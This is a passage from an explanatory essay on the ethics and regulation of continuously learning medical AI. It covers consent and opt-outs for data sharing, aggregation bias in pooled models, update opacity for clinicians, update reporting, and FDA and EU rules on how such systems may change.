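
Ethics review could help. In its guidance, the University of Washington tells its IRB to check that researchers select subjects fairly, that the benefits justify the risks, and that monitoring can detect harm from errors or unexpected behaviour. A board could ask who receives free devices and whether the model has worked for similar patients, but it could not remove the maker's financial interest.

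### Judging learning by its risk

Another approach is to stop sorting every activity into practice or research. In 2013, Ruth Faden, Nancy Kass and colleagues argued that the distinction is a poor guide to what needs oversight. In the learning healthcare system they describe, producing knowledge is a normal part of care and steadily improves it. They think the amount of oversight should depend on the risks and burdens that a learning activity adds for patients.

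A common example is a comparison of two standard blood pressure drugs. If doctors already choose between them out of habit, randomly assigning patients to one or the other may add no risk. A doctor can prescribe a drug for an unproven use without ethics review, because that counts as practice. Under the traditional distinction between research and practice, the randomized comparison requires more paperwork even though it may be safer.

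These ideas have had limited influence on US law. *Blurred Lines* (2019) criticises the revised Common Rule, which took more than five years to finalise, for doing little to accommodate learning healthcare. The theory also needs updating for AI. *The HALO Model* notes that the theory predates modern AI systems and that existing oversight was not designed for systems that keep learning after deployment.

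Quality improvement is an older exception to the research rules, for projects that aim to improve care promptly in a particular place. According to the University of Florida's *QIvR Table* (2026), research typically follows a fixed protocol and may put subjects at risk, while a quality improvement project adjusts its methods as data come in and, by design, adds no risk to patients except possibly to their privacy. An adaptive system also adjusts as data come in, but it often adds risks beyond privacy. Sparrow and colleagues find the quality improvement label more plausible when a hospital tunes a model for its own patients, but still oppose applying it to adaptive systems in general.

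Critics of the learning-healthcare approach object that calling something a "learning activity" doesn't make the developer's relationship with the patient the same as a doctor's. Several ethicists also think that burdensome learning activities need research-style protocols. Wouters, van der Graaf and colleagues (2021) write in *Towards a Responsible Transition to Learning Healthcare Systems in Precision Medicine* that even ethicists who favour the approach broadly agree that a simple notice can replace consent only if the learning adds no substantial risk beyond that of ordinary care.

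The table shows how this condition might apply to a glucose system. It assumes that the developer tests every update before release.

| How the system learns | What it adds to ordinary care | Suitable protection |
|---|---|---|
| Uses readings that it collects anyway | Mainly a privacy risk | Clear notice and an opt-out |
| Asks for extra blood tests to label the data | Discomfort and time | Consent to the extra tests |
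| Withholds some warnings at random | A risk of missed highs or lows | Ethics review and explicit consent |
| Tries insulin doses that look worse for the child | A risk of severe lows | None that would make this acceptable |

Risk is a better guide than the label "research", which would cover every row in the table. But a maker who estimates the risk has an interest in estimating it low. Wouters and colleagues also warn that the usual argument assumes familiar treatments that doctors use interchangeably, whereas precision medicine often involves new ones with less certain risks. A newly updated model also has less certain risks, so its maker should have to show that they are ordinary, for example through silent testing, before relying on a notice.

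Eto, Miller, Lifson and colleagues (2026) recommend matching ethical and regulatory review to a project's stage of development and its possible effect on people. *Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems* cites adaptive drug trials as the precedent for systems that keep learning. For more than 30 years, these trials have updated how they assign patients as results arrive. This precedent supports continuous learning, but it also supports calling that learning research, because people in adaptive drug trials are research subjects and normally give consent.

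### What patients owe to earlier patients

Defenders of learning healthcare also appeal to reciprocity. As Wouters and colleagues describe the argument, today's patients benefit from earlier medical research and would help advance it in turn. Faden and colleagues' ethical framework includes a duty for patients to contribute to learning. The argument fits the glucose monitor well, because the first useful warning a newly diagnosed child receives depends on other children's records.

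The argument works best for contributions that involve little burden or risk. A family that has benefited from thousands of other records has a good reason to share its own, but not to accept a riskier insulin dose, since earlier families didn't take that risk merely by wearing a sensor.

The reciprocity argument is also weaker for patients whom the model serves badly, since they have received less. Patients owe the debt to other patients, not to the company that holds the data. A maker that relies on reciprocity should accept some duties in return, such as ensuring that the contributors and people like them can use the improved product.

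### When people like the contributor do worse

Sparrow and colleagues expect many makers to pool data so that all copies of a system stay the same. Because of aggregation bias, some contributors would gain nothing, while others, and people like them, would get worse care after an update. Sparrow and colleagues accept that research need not benefit its subjects. But they think it is very hard to justify asking people to bear burdens for research that will probably make care worse for people like them. They say that doing so would use those people as mere means to others' ends. They conclude that ethics would severely limit federated learning.

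This argument conflates supplying data to a pooled model with having to use that model. In the sensor example, the shared correction of 1 mg/dL leaves the minority, who need 10, with a squared error of 81. If the minority families withheld their data, the correction would be 0 and their children's squared error would rise to 100. Contributing data therefore helps children like theirs. The harm comes from having to use a shared correction when a separate one would suit them better.

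The remedy in such a case is to let those children use a different model, or one that gives more weight to their own data. Stopping them from contributing would only make the shared model worse for them. The earlier hospital comparisons showed that small groups often gain the most from pooling, so a general presumption against federated learning could harm some of the patients it is meant to protect.

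The objection remains strong where a maker knows that an update will make care worse for a group and gives that group no alternative. Consent could partly answer it, since someone who understands the likely result and agrees to help others is not simply a means to their ends. However, a patient who agrees to share data has not thereby agreed to receive worse care.

Sparrow and his co-authors do not appear to have published a formal reply to the commentaries. *Federated learning, ethics, and the double black box problem in medical AI* (2025), which Hatherley co-wrote, returns to the subject but says only that continual learning systems may need to be classified and regulated as clinical research.

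### What ethics review would change

If the learning is research, a review board would normally have to review it before the system is used. Boards are used to studies that end once the question is answered, but an adaptive system may keep learning for as long as it is on sale. A board would therefore need to approve limits on how the model may change and decide when to review the results again.

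Another commentary, *Adaptive Machine Learning as Research* (2024), asks in its subtitle whether the cure fits the disease. One reason to doubt it is that the Common Rule tells review boards not to count the possible long-range effects of applying new knowledge among the risks of research. Bioethics Today's *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethics of Clinical Research* raises the same difficulty for biased medical AI, noting that some people may consider its later use outside a board's authority. Yet worse care after an update is one of the main harms that concern Sparrow and colleagues.

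A review board could argue that when a patient who contributed data receives the update during the study, the update is part of what the research does to her. That seems right, but it doesn't cover a patient who starts using the system later and never contributed data. Protecting that patient requires rules about the product as well as about research.

Research status would also create a presumption in favour of written consent. Hospitals often use diagnostic software without a formal consent procedure, so asking every patient could be expensive. Sparrow and colleagues acknowledge that boards might accept oral consent, treat consent to the system's use as covering the learning too, or waive consent. They recommend deciding case by case.

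Under the Common Rule, a waiver of informed consent requires, among other things, that the research pose no more than minimal risk, that it could not practicably be done without the waiver, and that the waiver not harm the subjects' rights and welfare. The FDA's rules have allowed a similar waiver since 2024. An intensive care unit could argue that asking unconscious patients for consent is impracticable, but the maker of a phone app would find that harder to argue because it could ask users through the app.

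The rules for children are stricter. A parent normally has to give permission, and if the research offers the child no prospect of direct benefit, the risk can ordinarily be only slightly more than minimal. A system that tries a worse insulin dose on one child to help others would exceed that limit.

Consent to a system's learning is separate from consent to treatment. Hatherley and Sparrow point out that changes in a system over time, and differences between sites, also create problems for informed consent. The way an insulin pump sets doses may change months after a family agrees to use it, even if the pump shares no data.

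Sparrow and colleagues also suggest limiting the learning to a subset of devices, treating it as research, and later releasing the results to everyone else. Patients in the subset could give proper consent, and the others would use a tested version. But a subset provides less data about small groups. If 1% of 10,000 children have a rare condition, a random subset of 1,000 would include only about ten. The developer could recruit more of these children, but that would raise the earlier worry that developers will pursue patients with valuable data.

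### What patients want

In *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, a survey of 13,806 patients in 43 countries, 57.6% had a positive view of AI in health care. General attitudes like these are a poor guide to whether patients want AI to learn from their data, because someone can view medical AI positively and still object to sharing their records.

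*Opinions of the UK general public and stroke survivors* reports the views of 83 volunteers on using routine health service data to predict strokes with AI, with patients included unless they opted out. Nearly all approved, on conditions that included using the data only for research and not selling it. Several suggested posters in doctors' surgeries, supermarkets and post offices to tell people they could opt out. The proposal was for a research project with a clear medical purpose, and support might be lower for a company that uses patient data to keep improving a commercial product.

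Other studies found less agreement. In the focus groups for *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, some patients thought their agreement to treatment already covered AI analysis, others wanted to give broad consent once, and a few wanted to consent every time. The patients worried more about sharing data with third parties than about use by their own care team. *Perspectives on Health Data Sharing Among Patients* found that patients with mental illness set stricter conditions for an opt-out system than patients with physical illness did.

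People seem to agree more about whether patients should be told that AI is used in their care than about whether they should be able to refuse it. In *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency*, 21 members of patient advisory councils rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Their ratings averaged 4.48 for informing all patients about how AI is used, but only 3.33 for the need for an opt-out. The group was small, highly educated and almost entirely white. But in Wales, most respondents to the survey in *Barriers and Facilitators to Health Care AI Adoption* thought patients should be able to refuse AI in their care.

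These results support giving patients clear notice, and at least offering an opt-out, when the learning adds little risk. They provide little evidence about exploration or updates, which most patients have probably never had to consider.

### Refusing the learning and keeping the care

Refusing AI altogether may mean losing a useful warning. A patient might prefer to keep the system but refuse some part of its learning, and how easy that is depends on the part:

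- **Sharing data.** The developer can leave a child's records out of the next training set while her monitor continues to work as before. England's national data opt-out follows the same principle. It generally stops the health service from using a patient's confidential information for research and planning but not for that patient's own care. Removing records that a model has already learned from is harder, and may require training it again without them.
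- **Exploration.** The system can always choose the action that currently looks best for the patient. The patient avoids the experiments but may miss finding out that another action works better for them.
- **Updates.** The maker would have to keep an old version running, which becomes less practical as versions accumulate, and the old version may become less accurate over time.
- **Personal learning.** If a seizure detector adapts only to its wearer, the learning is part of the care. Someone who refuses it can use the pooled model instead, but that is a different service.

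Opting out of data sharing doesn't protect a patient from a bad update. A child whose parents withhold her records is still treated using the next version of the system, which is trained on other children's records.

Opting out can also affect other patients. Suppose half of the minority families in the sensor example withhold their data, as do 10% of the other families. The minority's share of the training data falls from 10% to about 6%, the shared correction falls from 1 to about 0.6, and the squared error for minority children rises from 81 to about 89. Yamamoto, Ibuki and Nakazawa (2024), in *The Fine Balance Between Complete Data Integrity in Medical Adaptive Machine Learning*, frame the problem as balancing complete data against protecting research participants. In this example, the developer could compensate by giving the remaining minority records more weight, if it knows which families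 have left.

That drawback is a reason to explain why the data matter, but a weak reason to forbid refusal. Under US rules, people who refuse to take part in research that requires consent must not lose benefits to which they are otherwise entitled. It is less clear what a family is entitled to if every available monitor learns from its users. For a pooled model, the maker can usually solve this with a setting that turns off data sharing and leaves the warnings on. Without that setting, a family that needs the warnings has little choice about whether its data train the model.

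## Can clinicians tell what the system is optimising, and when that changes?

A family that turns off data sharing still gets each new version of the system, and so does the child's doctor. Both may notice that the warnings have changed but not know why.

The doctor may not know what the developer trained the system to predict, which could be long periods of high glucose, hospital visits or insurance costs. The doctor may also not know how the system got from this child's readings to tonight's warning, or why the same readings produced no warning a month ago.

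The developer chose the learning objective and could state it in a sentence, so a doctor who doesn't know it lacks information that the developer has. Individual predictions are harder to explain. A neural network may combine millions of parameters to make one, and even its developer may be unable to say why it gave a particular answer. Philosophers call this inference opacity. Hatherley distinguishes it from training opacity, in which experts can't say how the training data led to the model's parameters. He also introduces the term update opacity, for cases where experts can't say why a model's current version gives a different output from an earlier version for the same data.

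Knowing a model's objective doesn't make its workings any less opaque, and a doctor can understand every step of a model without knowing its objective. For example, a simple points score that predicts a patient's costs is easy to follow, but it will mislead a doctor who thinks it measures illness.

### A new model or a new goal

A model can change while its objective stays fixed. Suppose a developer refits the glucose model every month to minimise the average error in predicting high-risk weeks, and the latest records include many from a new sensor. The parameters change, and so do some children's warnings, but the developer is still minimising the average error.

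The goal itself changes if the developer picks a new label, such as a count of illnesses instead of the cost of care, or alters a weight in the reward. For example, if an app subtracts 0.05 from its reward for each notification and the developer raises that penalty to 0.15, the app will send fewer notifications, even if users respond to them exactly as before.

Lowering an alarm threshold usually doesn't affect the training, but it changes how the whole system balances missed events against false alarms.

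A change in a system's risk estimates and a change in its warning threshold can look the same to a doctor. Suppose a child with an estimated risk of 15% gets no warning because the threshold is 20%. After an update, the same readings produce a warning. The new model may put her risk at 25%, which gives the doctor a new reason for concern. Or the developer may have lowered the threshold to 10%, in which case her estimated risk is still 15% and the doctor has learned nothing new about her.

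Showing the estimated risk and the threshold beside each warning would let the doctor tell these cases apart, but it wouldn't reveal a change of label. If the model used to predict long periods of high glucose and now predicts hospital visits, a risk of 25% means something different.

### Two identical patients

Hatherley illustrates update opacity with a doctor who enters a patient's symptoms and history into a diagnostic system and accepts its diagnosis. The developer then updates the system. When a second patient arrives whose symptoms and history are the same in every relevant respect, the system gives a completely different diagnosis.

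The doctor can't assume that the newer answer is better. A new answer need not reflect any new medical knowledge, as the disagreements between almost equally accurate glucose models showed. The doctor also has to consider the first patient, who may still be receiving treatment based on the old diagnosis.

The disagreement adds to what philosophers call the reconciliation problem, which is how far doctors should revise their own judgement when a system they don't understand disagrees with them. A doctor can ask a colleague who recommends a different treatment for their reasons and check them, but has no comparable way to examine a neural network's reasoning. After an update, the doctor may have to weigh the system's new answer against both its old one and their own. Hatherley suggests that tired doctors may defer to the system or assume that the latest version is right.

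Human experts change their minds too, and medical guidelines change without every doctor learning why. Hatherley accepts that this can also cause harm. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, frequent and poorly explained changes to the rules on protective equipment confused doctors and made them distrust the advice. But an expert can usually answer questions about a change of opinion.

### Experiments with updated models

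People who use a system for a while learn when to rely on it and when to ignore it, but an update can make that experience misleading. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested standard training methods on data from three high-stakes fields and found that the updates were not compatible with what users had learned.

In a related experiment, paid online workers judged whether products on a simulated assembly line were defective, with advice from an AI system. They gradually learned when the advice tended to be wrong. Their performance fell when an update introduced mistakes in cases that the old version had got right. Hatherley writes that the performance of human-AI teams eventually returns to its earlier level as users learn how the new version behaves, but that patients could be harmed in the meantime.

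An invented example shows how a more accurate model can lead to worse decisions. Of 1,000 patients, 200 have heart failure. A doctor working alone makes the right decision for 80% of patients, with or without heart failure. The old model is right for 95% of patients without heart failure but only 45% of those with it, so the doctor has learned to ignore it for patients with heart failure. The new model is right for 87.5% of patients without heart failure and 85% of those with it.

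| | Right decisions, no heart failure | Right decisions, heart failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model alone | 760 | 90 | 850 |
| Doctor using the old model | 760 | 160 | 920 |
| New model alone | 700 | 170 | 870 |
| Doctor using the new model with old habits | 700 | 160 | 860 |
| Doctor who now always follows the new model | 700 | 170 | 870 |

The update gives the model 20 more right answers, so a developer who tests only the model would record an improvement, but the doctor who uses it makes 60 fewer right decisions. The doctor recovers only ten of those by changing habits. To get back to 920 right decisions, the doctor would have to find a pattern in the new model's errors, and there may not be one.

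In *Watch Out for Updates*, Wang and Yin (2023) studied what happens when a model's explanations change but its advice doesn't. They recruited people online and gave each 30 cases, with an announced update halfway through. In one experiment, 361 participants judged whether mushrooms were poisonous, a subject most people know little about. In two others, 394 and 412 participants judged whether borrowers would repay their loans. The system explained each prediction by highlighting the two features that contributed most to it. Everyone in an experiment received the same predictions, but after the update some participants saw the two features the old model would have highlighted, while others saw one or both replaced.

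Many participants noticed the change, especially those who had learned how the old model behaved. But the new explanations had no reliable effect on how often participants followed the advice. In the loan experiments, trust and satisfaction rose or fell depending on whether the new explanations fitted common sense better or worse than the old ones. In the mushroom experiment, neither changed reliably.

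Among participants who had understood the old model, those who perceived a larger change in the explanations tended to think the model had become more accurate. They had no feedback on accuracy, so they may have assumed that updates improve models. A doctor who makes the same assumption could mistake a harmful change for an improvement.

Updates are often unannounced. Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2025), in *What Lies Beneath?*, tested whether people noticed when the facial recognition model behind a search tool changed. In an online experiment, participants tried to identify people in historical photographs. Each of their eight searches used either a 2017 or a 2021 model, chosen at random, and participants were not told which. In a two-week diary study, ten regular users of a website for identifying people in American Civil War photographs could switch between an old model and a new one. The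 researchers report that people struggled to notice updates, that the updates affected users' behaviour and performance, and that users developed conflicting theories about what had changed.

None of these experiments involved medical decisions, and studies of clinicians using the same system before and after an update are hard to find. Clinicians know far more about their patients than the online workers knew about mushrooms or loans, so they may be better at spotting a strange recommendation. But they have less time to investigate it and may not learn for months whether it was right.

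### Explaining the difference between versions

Most tools for explaining AI predictions describe only the current version of a model. For example, a saliency map highlights the parts of an X-ray that most influenced the output, but it doesn't show why last month's version gave a different result. Hatherley proposes developing bi-factual explanations, which compare two cases that actually occurred. In his example, the doctor would learn why the current version gave one patient a different diagnosis than the old version gave an earlier patient.

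For a simple model, this comparison can be exact. Suppose a glucose model adds up two terms and sends a warning when the total reaches 3.5:

old score = 0.2 × (hours above 250 mg/dL) + 0.5 × (size of glucose swings)

new score = 0.3 × (hours above 250 mg/dL) + 0.1 × (size of glucose swings)

A child who spent 10 hours above 250 mg/dL, with swings of size 4, scored 4.0 under the old version and scores 3.4 under the new one. The change is

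(0.3 − 0.2) × 10 + (0.1 − 0.5) × 4 = 1.0 − 1.6 = −0.6

The patient loses her warning because the new version gives less weight to swings. If her doctor knows that large swings usually come before her dangerous highs, the doctor has good reason to disagree with the new version in her case. The doctor still doesn't know what in the new data led to the lower weight.

A large neural network has no such short formula, so an explanation tool can only approximate what changed. Hatherley warns that the approximation may be a convincing story instead of the real reason. He cites research in which explanation tools produced plausible explanations even for untrained models.

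Explanations can also make doctors more confident without making them more accurate. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), 16 clinicians in kidney medicine and obstetrics used a system designed to let them check its reasoning. Their confidence rose significantly, but their diagnostic accuracy did not. The study was so small that it could easily have missed a modest improvement in accuracy, and it did not test updates to the system.

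Hatherley concludes that, until better remedies exist, models simple enough for users to understand may often be the best choice for high-stakes decisions. Researchers dispute how often simple models are less accurate, which is the usual objection to them, and a small loss of accuracy may be worthwhile if doctors make better decisions with a model they understand. The weekly glucose predictions use logistic regression, whose weights a developer can compare directly between versions.

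### Deciding which updates to report

Developers can also describe each update in writing. A model card is a short document that describes how well a model performs in different conditions and for different groups of people. Hatherley suggests adding an update card for each new version, listing changes in accuracy, training data, known biases and typical errors. The card could also report whether the system now diagnoses a condition more readily.

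But an update card describes the model in general and doesn't explain an unexpected answer about one patient. Updates may also be too frequent for developers to write useful cards, or for doctors to read them.

In response to this problem, Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, propose reporting only the changes that matter to the people using the system. They argue that a notice about every update would overload users with unimportant information and disrupt their work. Total silence would leave users relying on outdated experience, and stopping all updates would let the system become less suited to current conditions. Their method has three steps:

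1. Before release, the developer lists the properties the system must have to work correctly, such as accuracy and resistance to changes in the data, and decides how to measure each one.
2. The measurements place the system in one of a few levels. A move to a lower level can lead to reassessment or a return to the old version.
3. If an update leaves the system in the same level, the developer compares its measurements with those at launch. If the difference exceeds a set limit, the developer tells users about the update.

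One simple version of the comparison adds up the absolute change in each measurement and reports the update if

|change in measurement 1| + |change in measurement 2| + … > limit

Ferrario and Hatherley describe a hypothetical system that helps emergency doctors decide whether to treat a stroke patient on site, transfer them to a specialist centre, or monitor them. Eight months after launch, an upgrade to the hospitals' scanners changes the images. The developer retrains the model on recent cases and adjusts its decision threshold. Overall performance improves slightly, but the system now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients. They would put a brief notice on the triage screen saying which patients the change affects. Doctors could tap it for more detail, and auditors would have a full record.

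They also want hospitals to acknowledge these notices, so that it is clear who knew about a change. For example, a patient might be harmed after a doctor relied on a system whose behaviour had changed four days earlier. Without an acknowledgement, the maker could show that the system still met its requirements, and the hospital could show that it had trained its staff at launch, but neither could show that the doctor knew about the change.

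This is the most practical of the proposals, but it depends heavily on what the developer measures. Suppose overall accuracy rises from 90% to 90.5%, while the share of patients over 75 whom the system recommends for transfer rises from 30% to 38%. With a limit of 3 percentage points, doctors would be notified if the developer measures both, because the total change is 8.5 points, but not if it measures only accuracy, which changed by 0.5 points.

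Measuring the transfer rate could still miss important changes. If the update adds a transfer recommendation for 8% of older patients and removes one for another 8%, the rate stays at 30% although 16% of these patients get different advice. Counting prediction flips as well would catch these changes.

Comparing each version only with the launch version can also miss changes that doctors need to know about. Suppose the transfer rate rises to 38%, and doctors get a notice and adjust. If the next update brings the rate back to 31%, they get no notice, because the rate is only 1 point from where it started, even though it has dropped 7 points from the rate they adjusted to. The developer should therefore also compare each version with the one doctors are using now.

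### Telling a clinician about the trade-off

With any of these remedies, a doctor might still not know that an update had improved average results but worsened them for the patient being treated. Comparing two versions can show that the system no longer issues a warning for a child because the new version gives less weight to swings, but not that the developer accepted more errors for children like her to reduce errors for others.

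An update card comes closest to showing clinicians what the system is optimising if it gives results for each patient group. A doctor who reads that accuracy rose overall but fell for people with kidney disease can see the conflict directly. Ferrario and Hatherley recommend reporting the reason for the update and any changes in the system's behaviour, approved uses and performance, especially for particular groups. Their list doesn't specifically mention the learning objective.

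The developer could state in plain language what the system optimises. For the glucose model, the developer might explain that training minimises the average error over all recorded weeks, so children with longer records count for more. The developer should also name the outcome the model predicts and the number of false alarms it accepts for each real one. The doctor would then know which trade-offs are possible. If the developer also sent a notice whenever one of these choices changed, the doctor could tell a new goal from a new model with the same goal.

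For one patient, a record of past predictions may be more useful than a general statement about what the system optimises. A glucose monitor's later readings show whether the highs it predicted occurred. The app could show that the current version was right in 14 of a child's last 20 weeks, and that the previous version would have been right in 17. A difference this small could be due to chance, and successful warnings may make the newer version look worse by preventing the highs it predicts. The difference would still give the doctor a reason to look more closely at whether a model based on averages might be failing the child.

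Many makers may not publish even the group results. Vijaytha Muralidharan and colleagues reviewed 692 FDA-authorised AI devices and reported in 2024 that only 3.6% of the approvals gave the race or ethnicity of the people studied. Without that information, a doctor can't tell whether the maker tested the device on enough patients from a particular group. Hatherley also cites evidence that developers often update a model without revising its documentation.

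There seems to be no comparable count of how many makers disclose their training targets. Obermeyer and colleagues were able to examine the cost target because they had access that outside researchers rarely get. A maker may want to keep its training method secret from competitors, but it can name the predicted outcome without publishing its code or data.

### Relying on a tested system without understanding it

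Some philosophers think doctors don't need to understand a system if tests show it is reliable. Juan Durán and colleagues defend a version of this view called computational reliabilism, which holds that a person is justified in believing a result if a reliable computer method produced it. Evidence of reliability includes good technical performance, a sound scientific basis, and acceptance by relevant communities. If the system is more reliable than the doctor, the doctor should normally defer to it.

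Doctors often use treatments before anyone can explain how they work. They prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew its mechanism, because experience showed that it relieved pain. Requiring an explanation for every prediction could deprive patients of a system that makes fewer mistakes than their doctors.

However, unlike aspirin, an adaptive system can change after doctors have learned how well it works. Tests of one version don't establish that the next is equally reliable, so the argument requires new tests after each update. As the heart failure example shows, these tests should also include doctors using the system. Hatherley adds that it is often unclear whether the system or the doctor is more reliable, and that claims of AI outperforming doctors have often been exaggerated.

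Reliability also depends on which patients the tests cover. A system may be better than doctors across the whole population but worse in one community or for patients with a particular disease. Hatherley sees no obvious reason to always prioritise one of these comparisons.

The choice can change what a doctor should do. Suppose a yes-or-no diagnosis has two equally likely answers, and the doctor and the system disagree. If the doctor is right with probability d and the system with probability s, and their errors are independent, the probability that the system is right this time is

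s(1 − d) / [s(1 − d) + d(1 − s)]

In the earlier example of an update, the system's accuracy rose from 85% to 87% overall but fell from 85% to 80% for people with kidney disease. If a doctor is right 80% of the time and knows only the system's overall figures, they would calculate that the probability that the system is right when they disagree has risen from 59% to 63%. For a patient with kidney disease, that probability has fallen from 59% to 50%, so the doctor has no reason to prefer the system's answer to their own.

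A doctor who has only the overall figure can still reasonably use it, because it is the best information available. But the maker may have the group figure, and the doctor may know something about the patient that neither figure reflects. Tested reliability is therefore a good reason to use a system, but not to withhold group results or stop doctors from overriding it.

Even group results can't settle every case. A patient may be over 80, have kidney disease and take an unusual drug, and the test data may include only 25 people like that. If the system was right for 20 of them, its measured accuracy is 80%, but its true accuracy for such patients could plausibly be from about 60% to above 90%. A broader group would give a more precise figure but would include many people who are less like the patient. The doctor has to judge which comparison is more relevant, however high the system's overall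 accuracy is.

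## What do regulators require when a system keeps changing?

A doctor can rely on an adaptive system only if someone tests each new version. Medical device law determines who tests new versions and which changes a manufacturer can release without prior approval.

Most device rules assume that a product stays the same. The maker submits evidence about one design, the regulator authorises it, and every copy sold afterwards should match it. Boris Babic and colleagues explained in *Science* in 2019 why this works badly for software that learns, and called this the update problem. Authorising only the version the regulator has examined prevents patients from benefiting from what the system could learn later, but authorising the learning process exposes them to versions the regulator has never seen. Babic and colleagues thought regulators should put less effort into planning for future changes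 and more into continuous monitoring, and should check that a system treats similar patients alike.

Under both American and European law, the maker describes future changes in advance, and the regulator or an outside assessor reviews the description.

### The American change control plan

A manufacturer can bring a device to the American market in three main ways. It can show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale (the 510(k) pathway), ask the FDA to classify a new kind of low- or moderate-risk device (De Novo), or, for the riskiest devices, obtain premarket approval. A later change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness ordinarily needs another submission. In December 2022, Congress made an exception for changes that follow a predetermined change control plan the FDA has authorised.

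The current recommendations are in the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). A plan has three parts. For the glucose monitor, they might look like this:

1. The description of modifications lists the specific changes the maker intends to make. FDA slides call this what the maker intends the algorithm "to become as it learns". The maker might plan to refit the weekly warning model twice a year on new records and to add support for one new sensor.
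2. The modification protocol explains how the maker will develop, test and release each change. An article in the National Law Review covers its main subjects, which are data, retraining, evaluation and update procedures. The maker has to set the pass marks beforehand, such as a minimum AUC and a minimum share of high-risk weeks detected.
3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the maker will limit the risks, for example by restoring the old version if missed highs increase.

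A new version that passes can go to every family without another review. The changes must stay within the device's intended use (Healthcare Dive), so the maker couldn't use this plan to turn the warning model into one that recommends insulin doses. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) mentions a flowchart in the guidance that helps makers decide when a change needs a new submission.

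The plan must also state whether an update will be the same on every device or adapted to a particular site or patient. A maker could therefore ask permission to fine-tune a model for each child, provided it can specify how the fine-tuning works and the limits it must stay within.

Innolitics' *2024 FDA Guidance* (2024) reproduces the previous edition, which had the same three parts. In that edition, a plan is only for changes that would otherwise need a new submission. For smaller changes, the maker generally just documents what it did, and it is the first to judge whether a change is small. If another company seeks 510(k) clearance by comparing its product with the glucose monitor, it must use the monitor as it was before any changes under the plan. This prevents a version the FDA hasn't examined from becoming the standard for other products, but a newcomer may only have to match an outdated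 model.

An early example is Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff without specialist training take ultrasound images of the heart. The FDA authorised it through the De Novo pathway in February 2020. In its 2021 action plan for AI software, the agency highlighted the product's change control plan for future modifications.

### Has the FDA authorised a device that keeps learning?

The FDA's guidance allows for continuous learning. The 2024 edition explicitly covers models that software updates automatically, without a human decision at each step. However, there seems to be no public record of an authorised device that retrains a pooled model on its users' data and installs the result automatically.

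Regulators can treat a system differently when it adapts to a single patient. In May 2023, the FDA cleared the dosing software for the iLet, an insulin pump that starts with little information beyond the wearer's body weight and keeps adjusting its doses to that person's glucose readings. The FDA authorised the way the software adapts without examining the settings it would eventually reach for each wearer. Some people would call this software a control algorithm rather than AI.

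The pump's adjustments were easier to justify than continuous retraining of a pooled model would be, because they affect one person and the pump measures the results within hours. They also follow a fixed procedure, which reviewers can test on many kinds of patients before the device goes on sale. A pooled model that retrains itself could make the same mistake in thousands of homes at once, and the people it harms may not be the ones whose data caused the change.

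Even with human checks, passing a test repeatedly becomes less convincing. Suppose a maker tries 20 retrained versions that are no better than the current one, and each has a 5% chance of looking better on the test data by luck. The chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

The 2024 edition of the guidance requires makers to keep test data out of training, but measured performance can still be inflated if the maker keeps using the same test to choose between versions. A good protocol would limit the number of attempts or use fresh test data for the final check.

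### Generative AI and the clinician's licence

A change control plan works best when the maker can list the changes it expects. That is harder with generative AI, which produces text, images or other content in response to open-ended requests. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way.

In August 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with questions for the public. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes the discussion paper's framework for judging risk, which has two axes: what the software does, and how serious the consequences would be, from limited to severe, if someone relied on a wrong output. The first axis has four levels, which the table illustrates with a hypothetical generative assistant for diabetes.

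| Activity | What the assistant might do |
|---|---|
| Non-directive | Summarise a child's week of glucose readings |
| Directs an action | Tell the parents to change tonight's insulin dose |
| Takes an action under a clinician's supervision | Change the pump's settings while a nurse monitors it |
| Fully autonomous | Change the settings by itself |

Risk rises along both axes. The framework is sensible, but neither axis measures how harm is distributed. An assistant whose wrong answers are spread evenly over all children could get the same rating as one whose wrong answers nearly all concern children with a rare form of diabetes.

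The paper also explores evaluating these devices somewhat like doctors, who are assessed for competence before they practise and checked further afterwards. The maker would first run the device through reusable tests of clinical knowledge, safety and communication, then show that it works in real or realistic conditions. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists options ranging from old patient records and silent testing to a randomised trial, depending on the risk.

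After release, the maker might repeat the original tests at intervals, have clinicians review a sample of real cases, and watch for declining performance. The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for this monitoring. Lenz, a regulatory consultant, writes that the agency has made similar offers for other devices but has been reluctant to honour them.

A random sample of cases would also contain few patients from small groups, so the maker would have to deliberately select more of these patients to detect harm to them.

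Lenz also points out that the paper doesn't explain how a maker should derive its pass marks. This is one of the most important decisions for individual patients, because if the pass marks cover only average performance, a version can pass no matter how its errors are distributed among patients.

Many generative products also depend on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that another company trains and the device maker adapts. That company can change the model on its own initiative, which may leave the device maker with a product that behaves differently and has a training objective the maker didn't choose. The discussion paper raises the question of how makers would detect and control such changes. One idea is a voluntary file in which foundation model developers give the FDA confidential information that device makers can refer to in their submissions.

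None of this is binding. The FDA says the paper is not draft or final guidance and does not propose any policy change. Comments closed on 19 October 2026, and RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the agency received more than 500, with widely differing advice. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* reports that American and British officials discussed better-suited rules for generative AI at a Boston conference that month. The FDA does not appear to have published a follow-up.

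### Substantial modification in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act, a general law on AI that entered into force in August 2024, uses the concept of a substantial modification. Under Article 3(23), a change to a system already on the market is substantial if it meets both of these conditions:

- The provider did not foresee or plan the change in the original conformity assessment, the procedure that establishes whether a system meets the legal requirements.
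- The change affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, or alters its intended purpose.

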